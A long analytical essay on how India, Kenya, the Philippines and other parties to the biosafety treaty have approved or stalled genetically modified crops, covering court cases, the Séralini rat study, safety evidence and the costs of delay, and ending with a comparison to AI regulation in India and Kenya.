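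Supporters reply that regulators elsewhere have examined similar crops. In 2022 Australia licensed an Indian mustard modified for herbicide tolerance and fertility, and judged its risk to people and the environment negligible. This is good evidence on toxicity but weaker evidence on environmental effects in India, because Australia has different insects, farms and wild relatives of mustard. According to Business Standard, the Indian government also pointed out that Indians already eat imported oil from modified crops. That is relevant to food safety, but not to whether modified mustard grown in India would cross with neighbouring crops.

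### Illegal planting

While officials delayed, farmers bought herbicide-tolerant cotton seed on the black market. *25% of cotton acres in India now grows illegal seed* (Jha, 2026) describes a study that estimated the illegal crop at 6.5 to 7.2 million acres in the 2025–26 season, or 24–30% of India's cotton area. The South Asia Biotechnology Centre conducted the study with support from two seed industry associations, which want the government to legalise the trait. But other evidence suggests that the illegal trade is large. An earlier estimate put sales at 7.5 million packets in 2020–21, and a Down To Earth reporter found packets of the seed in a district of Madhya Pradesh (*Silent spread*).

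The seed saves farmers money because they can spray glyphosate for about 800 rupees an acre instead of weeding by hand for 12,000 to 15,000. In Maharashtra, where farmers have planted the seed openly in protest, the study estimates that it makes up 58% of the cotton. Around 42% of the samples contained four added genes, including an insecticide gene that India has never approved.

Blocked approval is only part of the explanation. In 2016 Mahyco withdrew its application to sell a herbicide-tolerant cotton to protest a government proposal that would have made it share its technology with other seed companies. It later resumed its efforts but still needed more trials and a state's consent to hold them. Approval might not have ended the illegal trade, since unlicensed sellers could still have undercut the official price.

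Farmers who buy seed on the black market have no legal remedy if it fails, and regulators have little chance to manage resistant weeds. The government set up an inquiry into the illegal crop in 2018, but *India fails to weed out illegal herbicide tolerant cotton* reports that officials never published its findings. In the same article, Kranthi warns that pollen will reach ordinary cotton because Indian farms are so small. India's experience supports both sides of the mustard dispute. Refusing a crop that farmers want can leave the government with less control over it, but farmers who already spray illegal cotton would probably also ignore a ban on spraying mustard.

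Farmers disagree about what should happen next. The Pioneer's *Gujarat farmers seek next generation of GM crops, urge science-led policy* (2026) reports that a group in Gujarat asked for newer modified crops in November 2026. Five months earlier, the nationalist union had demanded an end to the existing modified crop.

### Gene editing and American pressure

In March 2022 India exempted gene-edited plants from the central committee's approval if scientists had made small changes to existing genes and left no foreign DNA. Developers still need biosafety committees to confirm this, but they avoid the stage at which mustard and aubergine stalled. In May 2025 the government announced two edited rice varieties from its own research institutes. That year it also chose light guidelines for AI that rely mostly on existing laws, so its caution about modified crops does not come from a general distrust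 of new technology.

Official signals on modified crops remain mixed. Choubey (2026), in *Minister Shivraj Singh Chauhan bats for non-GM research*, reports that the agriculture minister favoured unmodified pulses and oilseeds in July 2026. Later that month, according to Prokerala's *Roundtable calls for science-based steps to expedite safe adoption* (2026), his ministry publicised a meeting of experts who wanted faster approvals for both modified and gene-edited crops. The government's agricultural research council helped organise the meeting.

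The United States has pressed India to buy modified products, especially for animal feed. *India May Allow GM Animal-Feed Imports From US in Trade Deal* (Parija and Srivastava, 2025) reported that India might admit soybean meal and distillers' grains, the residue left after making ethanol from maize. In February 2026 the two countries announced an interim trade framework that lowered an American tariff on Indian goods from 25% to 18% (Veeresha, *India-USA Interim Trade Deal, 2026*, 2026). By July the talks on a full agreement had stalled. In October the American grain industry proposed maize for India's ethanol plants. *US pitches maize for India's E85, SAF ethanol push* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the industry wanted India to judge the maize by its carbon emissions and not only as modified grain.

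India's public position hardened. In Business Standard's *India will never allow imports of genetically modified products* (2026), Piyush Goyal, the commerce minister, says that India has never admitted a modified product and never will. The first claim is false, because India has approved oils from modified soybeans and canola. In August 2021, when Goyal was already commerce minister, it also agreed to import 1.2 million tonnes of meal from modified soybeans because poultry farmers were short of feed.

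Rising feed prices in early 2026 put the government under similar pressure. Allowing imports of soybean meal and distillers' grains is the easiest concession it could make, because nobody can plant them and poultry farmers want them. This would help American exporters, but Indian farmers still could not plant a modified food crop unless the committee, the states and possibly the Supreme Court agreed.

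## Kenya's ten-year import ban and its aftermath

Kenya's cabinet banned the import and planting of genetically modified crops in November 2012, although the country already had a biosafety law and an agency to carry it out. One alarming study of rats prompted the decision. The cabinet set no expiry date, so the ban remained after the study was retracted. A new government lifted it in 2022, but lawsuits slowed the reversal. In December 2026, Kenyan farmers, like Indian ones, could legally grow only one modified crop, cotton.

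### The regulator before the ban

Kenya was the first country to sign the Protocol, in May 2000, and it ratified in 2002. A national law took much longer. In *Kenya Biotechnology Report*, Onsongo (2008) was still hoping that parliament would pass the biosafety bill. The president signed the Biosafety Act in February 2009, after years of preparation partly funded by foreign donors.

The Act created the National Biosafety Authority to decide on research, imports and planting. The environment court's judgment in *Law Society of Kenya v Attorney General & 3 others* (Kenya Law, 2023) includes the chief executive's account of how the authority works. It advertises each application in at least two national newspapers, sends it to other agencies and outside experts, and assesses the risks. It must decide within 150 days, compared with 270 under the Protocol. By late 2012 Kenya also had regulations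 on laboratory work, release into the environment, trade and labelling.

### A two-year study of rats

On 19 September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues published a study of a maize variety that Monsanto had modified to survive the weedkiller Roundup. They divided 200 rats into twenty single-sex groups of ten and followed them for two years. One control group of each sex ate ordinary maize and drank plain water. Other groups ate the modified maize, grown with or without Roundup, as 11, 22 or 33% of their diet. The rest ate ordinary maize and drank water containing one of three doses of Roundup.

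The researchers reported that treated rats tended to die earlier and that treated females developed more large breast tumours. In some treated groups, up to seven of the ten females died early, compared with two of ten in the control group. Newspapers around the world printed photographs of rats with huge tumours. Journalists who saw the paper in advance had agreed not to show it to other scientists, so many of the first stories contained no outside criticism.

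The groups of ten rats were too small to reliably distinguish an effect from a few chance deaths. International guidelines call for at least fifty animals of each sex per group in a cancer study. The rats also came from a strain that often develops tumours in old age on any diet. Each sex had one control group for nine treated groups, so an unusually healthy control group would have made all nine treatments look harmful. Higher doses did not consistently do more damage, and some groups of males that ate modified maize had fewer early deaths than the controls.

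Séralini replied that he had designed a toxicity study, not a cancer study, and that ten animals per group was acceptable for that purpose. But the tumours were what alarmed people, and the experiment could not provide reliable evidence about them. The European Food Safety Authority had concluded by 4 October that the study was too poor to use for assessing risk. Kenya's cabinet imposed its ban five weeks later.

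The journal announced in November 2013 that it would retract the paper. Its editor had found no fraud but considered the results inconclusive. Séralini's supporters fairly objected that journals normally retract papers for misconduct or serious error, not for weak results. Another journal republished the paper in June 2014 without a new experiment to resolve the doubts. Researchers in a later EU-funded study fed the same maize to rats for two years, using fifty of each sex per group to test for cancer, and found no harm.

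### A ban with no end date

On 8 November 2012 the cabinet told the public health minister, Beth Mugo, to use public health law to ban the planting of modified crops and the import of modified food and feed. The Court of Appeal ruling *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (Kenya Law, 2025) notes that the cabinet did this even though the Biosafety Act was in force and the authority already had its regulations.

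Under the Act's procedure, the authority would have had to examine one crop at a time and invite public comments. The cabinet instead banned every modified crop because of Séralini's study of a single crop. That study did not cover the insect-resistant maize that Kenyan scientists were testing, which contained a different gene.

The ban was to last until the government had reviewed the evidence on human health, but the cabinet set no deadline for the review. A taskforce under Professor Kihumbu Thairu delivered its report in 2014, and the government has never published it. A parliamentary committee listed the report among the documents it had studied, so some politicians had evidently read it, but farmers, companies and campaigners could not check whether it supported the ban.

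The authority's chief executive later told the environment court that the rat study had been the only basis for the ban and that its retraction put the government under immense pressure. The ban remained after the retraction because the cabinet had tied it to its own review, not to the study. In August 2015 William Ruto, then deputy president, said the government would allow modified crops within two months, but the ban stayed for another seven years. According to the legal scholar Khamala, the High Court also dismissed a demand in 2015 for public participation in any decision to lift the ban, on the grounds that it was premature.

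Ministers risked little by leaving the ban in place. Kenyan farmers had never grown a modified crop commercially, so few of them missed it, while a minister who lifted the ban could take the blame for the next health scare. If a government banned a popular AI product on similar evidence, its users would complain at once. Exporting countries also put little pressure on Kenya. The ban would have been hard to defend under the SPS Agreement, but no country brought a WTO case against it.

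### Field trials and cotton under the ban

The ban did not cover research, and the state research organisation, KALRO, continued to test modified crops in greenhouses and enclosed plots with the authority's permission. In June 2015 KALRO and the African Agricultural Technology Foundation applied to release MON810, the insect-resistant maize that Spanish farmers grow. At first the authority approved it only for national performance trials, in which officials test new varieties before farmers can buy them. In June 2021 the plant health inspectorate recommended several of the varieties for release, but the ban kept them off farms.

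Insect-resistant cotton did reach farmers. The first application to introduce it was made in 2001, according to ISAAA AfriCenter (2023), which promotes modified crops. KALRO completed the performance trials in 2019, and the cabinet approved planting that December, while its general ban was still in force. The government hoped the cotton would help create 50,000 jobs and earn 20 billion shillings a year from clothing exports.

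Health fears were weaker for cotton because people mainly wear it, although they also eat oil pressed from its seeds. The cabinet was evidently willing to make an exception for a crop that served its industrial plans. It had to make the exception itself because the authority's approval was not enough while the ban lasted. Eighteen years had passed since the first application. Kenya had no biosafety law for the first eight, and the ban accounts for only seven of the rest.

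### The 2022 reversal and the lawsuits

By October 2022 Kenya was in its worst drought for forty years, and more than four million people needed food aid. Ruto had become president in September. On 3 October his cabinet lifted the ban and authorised the planting and import of modified varieties of white maize, the kind Kenyans eat. Nine days later the authority approved MON810 for planting and sale. The drought was a good reason to allow imports, but seed approved for planting in October could not help people who were already hungry.

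The government lifted the ban much as it had imposed it, through a cabinet decision without published evidence. The cabinet said it was following the taskforce's recommendation, but nobody outside government could confirm this. Opponents used that against the government in court.

Opponents had filed at least four petitions against lifting the ban by mid-January 2023. The Law Society of Kenya filed in the Environment and Land Court, while the lawyer Paul Mwangi, the Kenya Peasants League and a group from the town of Kitale filed in the High Court. In December 2022 the High Court, citing precaution, ordered the government not to act on lifting the ban until the court had heard the evidence. The attorney-general argued that the order had no scientific basis and restricted people who wanted to trade or eat modified food. The Court of Appeal refused to remove the order (Olage 2023, *Court of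 Appeal Upholds Ban on GMOs Importation*).

In June 2023, High Court judge Mugure Thande declined to combine the cases. She found that the environment court could rule only on environmental rights, while the High Court petitions raised wider ones. The two courts therefore heard separate challenges to the same cabinet decision.

The environment court ruled first, in October 2023, when Justice Oscar Angote dismissed the Law Society's case. He found that the authority had consulted the public about MON810 and that no law required the cabinet to do so before it made policy. He noted that the cabinet had not consulted the public before the 2012 ban either. The Law Society complained that the government had withheld information, but it had never requested it in writing. Angote held that Kenya's laws were adequate to assess whether modified maize was safe, but he did not decide that question himself.

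Angote's judgment also required KALRO to get a licence from the environment agency before planting MON810 commercially. Experts could begin the reports needed for it only after the biosafety authority had approved the crop. As in India, a developer who satisfied the main regulator still needed other authorities to agree.

The High Court's order remained in force for another year. In November 2024 a different High Court judge, Lawrence Mugambi, struck out the remaining petitions because the environment court had already decided the issue. His colleague had found in 2023 that the two sets of cases were different, so the petitioners had a reasonable argument for appeal. Down To Earth's *Kenya's High Court dismisses anti-GMO cases clearing way for cultivation, import* reported that farmers and the government were now free to grow and import modified crops.

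Four months later, on 7 March 2025, the Court of Appeal barred the government from taking any further action to allow imports or carry out the 2022 decision until it had heard the appeal. The judges noted that the government did not dispute that modified crops would be hard to remove once they had spread. If the court allowed planting in the meantime, a later ruling for the petitioners might have no practical effect.

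This reasoning is strong for seed and for whole maize that a farmer could plant. It is weaker for flour or milled feed, which cannot grow, but the court's order applied to imports of modified crops and food in general. OFI Magazine's *Kenya's Court of Appeal issues injunction on genetically engineered products* reports that feed and seed companies had already taken steps to import when the order stopped them. Greenpeace Africa called the order a triumph for farmers and consumers.

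The judges preserved the situation as it stood on the day of the ruling, including steps officials had already taken, and did not rule on whether modified food was safe. A lawyer in Nation's *Activists praise court ruling against GMOs, call for alternative farming methods* overstated the ruling by saying the 2012 ban would remain until Kenya had evidence that the food was safe. The judges expected the delay to last "a couple of months" and asked for a hearing in 2025. The court does not appear to have decided the appeal by early December 2026, 21 months after the ruling.

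### Imports, trials and planting in late 2026

A second dispute concerns a newer insect-resistant maize, MON 89034, which the authority approved in 2025, according to Milling MEA's *Kenyan scientists defend voluntary adoption of Bt maize*. K24 Digital's *GMO maize on trial as science meets the law in Kisumu court* describes a petition by four people who argue that the maize may violate their rights to health, safe food, property and a clean environment. Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Temporarily Stops Govt From Handling, Transferring, or Using GMO Maize* reports that Justice Joe Omido, in Kisumu, barred new approvals for modified maize while the case continued. He has since heard final arguments and asked for written submissions by July 2026, but does not appear to have issued a judgment.

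The legal position therefore depends on the crop and on what somebody wants to do with it:

| Activity | Under the 2012 ban | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Field trials | Legal with the authority's approval | Legal with approval; new maize and potato trials planned, but the Kisumu order restricts maize approvals |
| Planting cotton | Illegal until December 2019 | Legal |
| Planting maize | Illegal | On hold because of court orders; also needs an environmental licence |
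| Importing modified food and feed | Illegal | On hold because of the Court of Appeal's order |

The Star's *No GMO will enter Kenya without approval, Government assures* (2026) reports that farmers grow genetically modified cotton in 30 dry counties. In July 2026 the National Biosafety Authority told customs and plant health officers to check that it had cleared every modified plant, animal, microbe and veterinary vaccine entering the country, according to allAfrica's *NBA Tightens GMO Import Rules, Requires Mandatory Clearance* (2026). The Biosafety Act had made the authority responsible for clearing these imports in 2009.

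The authority also campaigns against misinformation. Capital FM's *NBA steps up nationwide campaign to counter GMO misinformation* (2026) describes a ten-kilometre walk on the coast that attracted more than 330 people, and quotes the acting chief executive saying that the authority is neither for nor against the technology. An authority official made that harder to believe by testifying in the Kisumu court that biotechnology is a critical tool against hunger, as reported in Eastleigh Voice's *Court hears final arguments in GMO maize case*. A regulator has to defend its approvals in court, but people who already distrust it may see little difference between defending a decision and promoting a crop.

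### Objections from farmers and consumers

Not all the objections concern health. *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs* (Leny, 2026) reports fears that modified maize will cross with local varieties, that multinational companies will control seed, and that cheap imports will hurt Kenyan growers. The Law Society added that exporters of crops such as baby corn would have to pay for tests to prove their produce was unmodified, a cost that also worried Zambia in 2002.

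Modified maize could plausibly cross with neighbouring crops because maize pollen travels on the wind, Kenyan plots are small and many farmers save seed. The Law Society argued that officials could therefore never recall a modified maize, and that Kenya had no rules to compensate a farmer whose crop it contaminated. A compensation fund would address the second objection without a ban.

The Law Society also warned that farmers might infringe patents without knowing it, and cited Monsanto's successful case against the Canadian farmer Percy Schmeiser. The case only weakly supports that warning, because the court found that Schmeiser knew, or should have known, that the seed he saved and planted had Monsanto's gene. Monsanto also supplied the gene in KALRO's maize without charging royalties. Separately, farmers gained more control over ordinary seed in November 2025, when a High Court judge in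 Machakos struck down rules that penalised trade in uncertified seed.

Critics' best argument may be that pests are not the main reason for Kenya's low yields. Many farmers already have access to good hybrid seed but lack fertiliser and healthy soil. Stephen Mugo, the authority's scientific witness in Kisumu, partly agreed, saying that modified traits are one tool among several. This suggests that gains from the maize will be modest, but it doesn't justify forbidding farmers to try it.

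Some farmers want to plant genetically modified crops. In the opinion piece *Delayed Planting of Genetically Modified Crops in Kenya is Costly*, Bor, a maize grower, complains that farmers like him lose money every day while the courts deliberate. Wamuswa reports in *Feed makers push for GM crops as raw material crisis bites* that feed makers have also asked for modified crops because they are short of raw materials.

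### What the delay cost

According to evidence in the Kisumu case, Kenya loses more than 400,000 tonnes of maize a year, about a tenth of what it needs, to stem borers, the caterpillars that the genetically modified maize resists. The ban caused only part of this loss, because not every farmer would have bought the seed and the trait does not kill every borer. In South Africa, one of the main borer species evolved resistance to MON810 within about a decade. MON 89034 contains two insecticidal proteins, which should slow resistance.

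The Breakthrough Institute's *Genetically Modified Crops in Kenya* argues that higher yields would also reduce the clearing of forest for farmland. The institute, an American think tank that favours the technology, estimates that a five-year delay cost about $157 million for maize, cotton and blight-resistant potatoes. That is roughly three dollars per Kenyan, though farmers with bad infestations lose more. The estimate depends on how quickly farmers would have adopted the crops and how much their harvests would have risen. It also cannot isolate the effect of the ban, because the ban never covered trials and officials were still only planning trials of a modified potato in June 2026.

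In 2017, the economist Justus Wesseler and colleagues estimated that between 440 and 4,000 Kenyans might have lived if farmers had adopted insect-resistant maize in 2006. They assumed that the maize would have been ready by then and that the extra food would have reduced malnutrition. The estimate is very uncertain, and even if the assumptions are right, the ban could be responsible for only some of the deaths because it did not begin until 2012.

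Import restrictions do a separate harm, which varies with the harvest. In September 2026, after another drought, allAfrica's *Drought-Hit Kenya Should Lift Ban On GMO Maize Imports* (2026) reported that Kenya might need to import about two million of the four million tonnes of maize it requires. Its writer, the South African economist Wandile Sihlobo, warned that Kenya's rules could keep out South African white maize, most of which is genetically modified. Kenya usually buys from Tanzania and Uganda, where farmers do not grow modified maize commercially, so the harm this time will depend largely on how much those two countries have left to sell.

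## Why some treaty members stalled and others approved crops

India, Kenya, Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and the Philippines all belong to the Protocol. India and Kenya have kept most modified crops off their farms for years, while farmers in the other four countries grow modified crops for food or feed. The treaty therefore does not force its members into regulatory paralysis, but it could still make paralysis more likely.

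### Parties and non-parties compared

Ludlow and colleagues compared 55 countries up to 2019 and found that 19 of the 49 treaty parties (39%) had adopted modified crops, as had five of the six non-parties (83%).

Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers, gives the probability of a gap this wide if membership made no difference. If the 24 adopters were scattered at random among the 55 countries, at least five would be among the six non-parties about 5% of the time. Including equally unlikely results in the opposite direction raises the figure to about 8%. Researchers usually want less than 5%, so the result is borderline.

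The choice of countries matters more than the arithmetic. Ludlow and colleagues set aside the 121 parties that grew no modified crops for reasons other than regulation. They therefore selected countries partly by the presumed cause, which builds part of the conclusion into the sample. They reply that the omission makes the treaty look better, since all 121 are non-adopters. But they also left out most of the 23 non-parties among the United Nations' 193 members.

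The comparison's count of adopters also looks too low. The same article refers to 29 countries that produce modified crops, five more than the comparison includes. Only five producers were outside the treaty, so the five missing countries must be parties. Across all UN members, 24 of 170 parties grew modified crops (14%), compared with 5 of 23 non-parties (22%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. This wider count is also flawed because it includes countries with hardly any farmland.

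Even a clear gap would not show that the treaty caused it. The five producers outside the Protocol are Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile and the United States, all members of the Miami Group of exporters. Hansen and Wingender (2022), in *National and global impacts of genetically modified crops*, list four of them among the countries whose farmers began planting modified seed when it became available in 1996, four years before governments adopted the Protocol. These countries stayed out largely because they already grew the crops. Ludlow and colleagues accept that their figures are "not a proof of causality".

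Delay also happens without the treaty. Several Australian states blocked genetically modified canola for years after the national regulator licensed it in 2003. Ludlow and colleagues cite an estimate that the delay cost Australia A$485 million.

### Four parties that approved crops

Farmers in southern Brazil began planting modified soya smuggled from Argentina in the second half of the 1990s, according to Global Issues' *A Decade of Legal GM Soy in Brazil* (2013). A technical commission cleared the soya in 1998, but a consumer group persuaded a court to block it because nobody had carried out an environmental impact study. Farmers kept planting it, and in 2003 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government issued temporary measures that legalised the sale of the illegal harvest. Down To Earth's *Decides to lift ban on genetically modified crops* attributes this decision to the growing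 black market. Brazil joined the Protocol in November 2003.

Brazil's Congress then passed a 2005 law that let the commission decide for itself whether a crop needed an environmental study, which removed the argument that had succeeded in court. A council of ministers could still intervene, but in 2008 it approved two maize varieties over the objections of the health and environment agencies. A further change, described in EcoAméricas' *New law a boost for transgenics in Brazil*, let the 27-member commission approve crops by a simple majority instead of two-thirds. Monsanto, which developed the seed, had also found a way to collect royalties. *The institutional and legal environment for GM soy* describes a 2004 deal in which Monsanto, seed producers and soybean processors agreed to check royalty payments when farmers delivered their harvest to the mill. By 2019 Brazil had about 28% of the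 world's genetically modified crop area.

South Africa approved insect-resistant maize and cotton in 1997, six years before it joined the Protocol. By the time it joined, it already had large commercial farms, experienced scientists and a working approval procedure. But in October 2024 the Supreme Court of Appeal set aside the approval of a drought-tolerant maize after finding that officials had not properly considered its risks. The ruling did not affect the modified maize that farmers already grew.

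Nigeria joined the treaty in 2003 but had no biosafety law until 2015. Its new biosafety agency approved insect-resistant cotton in 2018 and an insect-resistant cowpea, a staple bean, in 2019. *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology* lists the cowpea among the few modified crops from public developers. Exports were not an obstacle, because Nigerians eat most of the cowpeas they grow and the European Union had barred Nigerian dried beans since 2015 over pesticide residues.

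The Philippines approved insect-resistant maize in 2002, four years before it became a party to the Protocol. The area planted with modified maize grew from about 10,800 hectares at first to 741,000 by February 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Poultry and livestock farmers rely on the grain for feed. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes the country's rules as grounded in the Protocol and says a standard evaluation takes 35 to 40 working days, so a party can follow the treaty and still decide well within the 270-day limit.

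### Golden Rice in the Philippine courts

The Philippines has struggled to get other modified food crops to farmers. Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The government's rice institute, PhilRice, developed it with the International Rice Research Institute, and regulators approved commercial planting in July 2021. In October 2022 they approved an insect-resistant aubergine from a public university.

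Opponents had already challenged the aubergine in court. In 2012 Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and campaign groups, sought a writ of kalikasan against its field trials. The writ is a Philippine legal remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. In December 2015 the Supreme Court permanently barred the trials. It also struck down the 2002 rules under which the government had approved modified maize, partly because they did not follow the national biosafety framework. Seven months later the court reversed its decision because the trials had finished and the government had written new rules.

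The treaty did help opponents here. The framework required public participation at every stage of a decision, in line with the Protocol, and the older rules did not fully meet that requirement. But the government replaced those rules in only a few months.

On 17 April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) revoked the Golden Rice permit. It also halted commercial planting of the aubergine until agencies could prove that both crops were safe and met all legal requirements. The court relied on precaution, but it also found a procedural fault. The committee that endorsed the rice trials in Isabela province had no local elected official when PhilRice applied in 2017, or when regulators issued the trial permit in May 2019. Regulators approved a new committee that included an elected official two months later. The judges held that this was too late, so the trial permit was invalid, and so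 was the commercial permit that depended on the trials.

The official's absence did breach a rule meant to give local people a say, but it has no bearing on whether the rice is dangerous. The demand for proof of safety is a bigger obstacle, because the court did not say how much proof would be enough.

The same judgment froze applications for every other modified organism, including imports and laboratory work. The court dropped that order in August 2024, citing the right to due process, as the Inquirer reported. PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to overturn the rest of the judgment. In December 2025 the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case, and the ban on both crops remained in force.

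Regulators have kept approving crops, and in April 2026 they cleared another modified rice, this one with extra iron and zinc. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that MASIPAG wants this rice suspended too. The group argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and falling real wages, and that company-owned seed could trap small farmers in debt.

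### What separates approved crops from stalled ones

| Crop | Growers before the decision | Public research body involved | Who settled the matter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soya, Brazil | Many, illegally | No | President and Congress | Legal since 2003 |
| Maize, South Africa | None | No | Regulator | Approved in 1997 |
| Maize, Philippines | None | No | Agriculture department | Approved in 2002 |
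| Cowpea, Nigeria | None | Yes | Regulator | Approved in 2019 |
| Golden Rice, Philippines | Few | Yes | Court | Permit revoked in 2024 |
| Aubergine, India | None | Yes | Minister | Blocked since 2010 |
| Herbicide-tolerant cotton, India | Many, illegally | No | Nobody yet | Not approved |
| Maize, Kenya | None | Yes | Cabinet, then courts | On hold |

Having a local developer does not distinguish the members that approved crops from those that stalled. Public institutes worked on Golden Rice, Indian aubergine and Kenyan maize, all of which stalled, while Monsanto's soya and maize succeeded.

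Export markets explain some decisions. Hansen and Wingender describe how Mexico permitted modified soya in 2012 and immediately withdrew permission because honey producers feared losing sales to the EU. Brazil's soya, by contrast, went largely to foreign buyers who accepted modified grain for feed. But Golden Rice and Indian aubergine were meant for domestic consumers, so fear of losing exports can't explain those cases.

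Treaty members differed most clearly in whether somebody outside the specialist regulator stepped in to stop the crop. A minister did so in India, the cabinet in Kenya and judges in the Philippines. This explanation is partly circular, because a crop can hardly stall unless somebody stops it or fails to act. It is more useful to compare the vetoes that lasted with those that did not.

Brazil's court order gave way after about five years because soya farmers were already growing the crop, earned a great deal of export income and had powerful allies in Congress. Golden Rice and Kenyan maize had few or no growers to defend them. But having many growers is not enough. Indian farmers plant illegal herbicide-tolerant cotton on millions of acres, but most have small farms, farmers' organisations disagree about modified crops, and state governments can refuse trials. Approvals therefore seem to stall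 for long only when someone outside the regulator can block them and no well-organised users would lose from the delay. This explanation fits the eight cases better than treaty membership does, though eight cases are too few to prove it.

Timing matters because it determines whether a crop has users when opponents organise. Hansen and Wingender cite research on three Andean countries, all of which have joined the Protocol. Bolivia and Colombia let developers do risk assessments and field trials at the same time, and approved modified crops before the opposition had spread from Europe. Peru required the two steps in sequence, and by the time a crop was ready, the opposition was strong enough to stop it.

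### The scientific record on safety

Whether these delays did harm depends first on whether the crops were safe. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine examined more than 900 publications for its 2016 review, *Genetically Engineered Crops*. Lubieniechi and colleagues report that the committee found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale differed from conventional crops in their risks to human health, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. The committee also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten modified food since the 1990s, with those in Western Europe, where they mostly had not, and found no difference that it could attribute to the food.

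The review found no clear sign that the crops had sped up the growth of American yields, and it called glyphosate-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem.

In 2017 Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported that six of the committee's 20 members had financial conflicts of interest that the published review did not disclose. That is a good reason to look for evidence from people with other interests. Ludlow and colleagues point to 131 EU-funded research projects, involving more than 500 research groups, that found modified crops no riskier than conventionally bred ones. This is strong support because European governments were not eager to approve the crops. The 4,485 official risk assessments that supporters often cite are weaker evidence than the same number of independent assessments would be, because many regulators examined the same crops using the same company data.

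Long-term effects are harder to rule out. In a 2015 statement that about 300 researchers signed, Angelika Hilbeck and colleagues denied that scientists had reached a consensus on safety and pointed to the lack of studies that follow people who eat modified food. Comparisons between whole populations would detect a large increase in a disease but could miss a small one. They could also miss small effects from many conventional foods, and regulators don't require anyone to study the people who eat those foods. The existing record mainly covers insect resistance and herbicide tolerance, so a crop with a very different trait would still need its own assessment.

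### The global cost of delay

Hansen and Wingender (2023) estimate that modified crops have delivered only about a third of their potential gains. They studied 60 crops in 120 countries from 1986 to 2019. Modified seed was available for four of these crops: cotton, maize, rapeseed and soya. For each country that approved one of the four, they measured how that crop's yields changed relative to crops with no modified varieties, such as wheat. They then compared this change with the change in countries that kept modified seed out. This removes the effect of anything that helped all of a country's crops equally, such as good weather.

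Yields rose by about 40% on average within ten years of approval. The gains were largest in poor, warm countries, where weeds and insects destroy more of the harvest. In countries with a climate and income like those of the United States, only cotton yields clearly rose. Hansen and Wingender calculate that modified crops added $39 billion to the value of world farm output in 2019, and that without bans they would have added another $69 billion. Growers have already achieved most of the potential gain from cotton, partly because they can export the fibre without special permission, but much less of the gain from maize.

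The $69 billion is a rough estimate of lost output, not lost income, which also depends on the higher cost of modified seed and the lower prices that follow a larger harvest. It also assumes that countries with bans would gain as much as similar countries that lifted them, although some may have had less suitable crops or weaker seed markets. The estimate covers all bans, whatever their cause, including European ones that began before the Protocol, so the treaty is responsible for only part of the loss.

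Not everyone would gain if every country could grow and import modified crops. Barbosa, Han and colleagues (2025) modelled this scenario in *The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies*. In their preliminary results, world crop prices fall by 1.3% and total consumption rises, but farm wages in Brazil fall by 2.6%, probably because cheaper crops elsewhere would compete with Brazil's. The model leaves out animal feed, the main use of soya and much of the maize crop, so its figures for individual countries are tentative.

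Critics also object that the gains go to large seed companies. Regulation makes this worse, whether or not a country belongs to the treaty. Lubieniechi and colleagues put the cost of getting a modified crop approved at more than $100 million. They also find that multinationals developed about 90% of the crops approved in Argentina and Canada, neither of which belongs to the treaty.

The delay probably hurt poor farmers whose crops suffered serious insect damage, as the trials of modified aubergine in Bangladesh suggest. The case for Golden Rice is less certain. Its opponents cited an Indian study that found little beta-carotene in the rice and rapid losses in storage. If that is true of the rice families would eat, the court's ban did them less harm than the rice's supporters think. The best way to find out would be to let some families grow, store and eat it.

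### AI users in India and Kenya

More than a billion people already use AI, and they can open an account without an import permit. A ban on the main chatbots would therefore be much harder to sustain than Kenya's ban on crops its farmers did not yet grow.

India briefly tried something close to a permit. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry told online platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indian users. Start-up founders and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. India's light-touch guidelines of November 2025 added voluntary measures and advisory bodies but no licensing authority. In February 2026 the government tightened its rules on AI-generated media, requiring platforms to label it and to remove unlawful material within hours. These rules govern what people publish and don't restrict which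 models they may use. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week.

Kenya's national AI strategy, launched in March 2025, emphasises computing infrastructure, data and local research. In a survey published that year, 42% of Kenyan internet users said they had used ChatGPT in the previous month, the highest share of any country surveyed.

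### Where a veto could stop AI

Some uses of AI do depend on an official's consent. Data centres need land, electricity and often water, so planners, utilities and courts can delay them. From late 2021 Ireland's grid operator largely stopped offering connections to new data centres around Dublin, although no law banned them. Indian states, which can refuse trials of modified crops, have instead competed for data centres, and in October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion project in Andhra Pradesh. A state that blocked such a project would lose investment and some control over its computing, but its residents could still use models that run elsewhere.

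Paralysis is more likely in public procurement. A ministry has to approve a budget and sign a contract before its staff can use a paid AI system, so they go without one if officials do nothing. In January 2025 India's finance ministry told employees not to use tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices, citing the confidentiality of government data. That July the High Court in the Indian state of Kerala barred its district judges from using AI to reach decisions. Such rules can keep AI out of courts, schools and public hospitals for years while private firms use it freely.

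Court orders work best against a company that has local staff or customers. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin, a project that scans irises to prove people are human, to delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans, and barred it from collecting more without a proper impact assessment. A court could stop an AI service in a similar way, but it could not recall an open-weight model people had already downloaded. Orders against popular services may also be short-lived. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline in the country in March 2023, and OpenAI restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy notices and age checks.

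The conditions that stalled crops are most fully present where the law already forbids a product until someone approves it, as it often does with medical software and driverless cars. India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said in 2023 that he would not allow driverless cars because drivers would lose their jobs. Few Indians have ever used one, so he risks little opposition from passengers.

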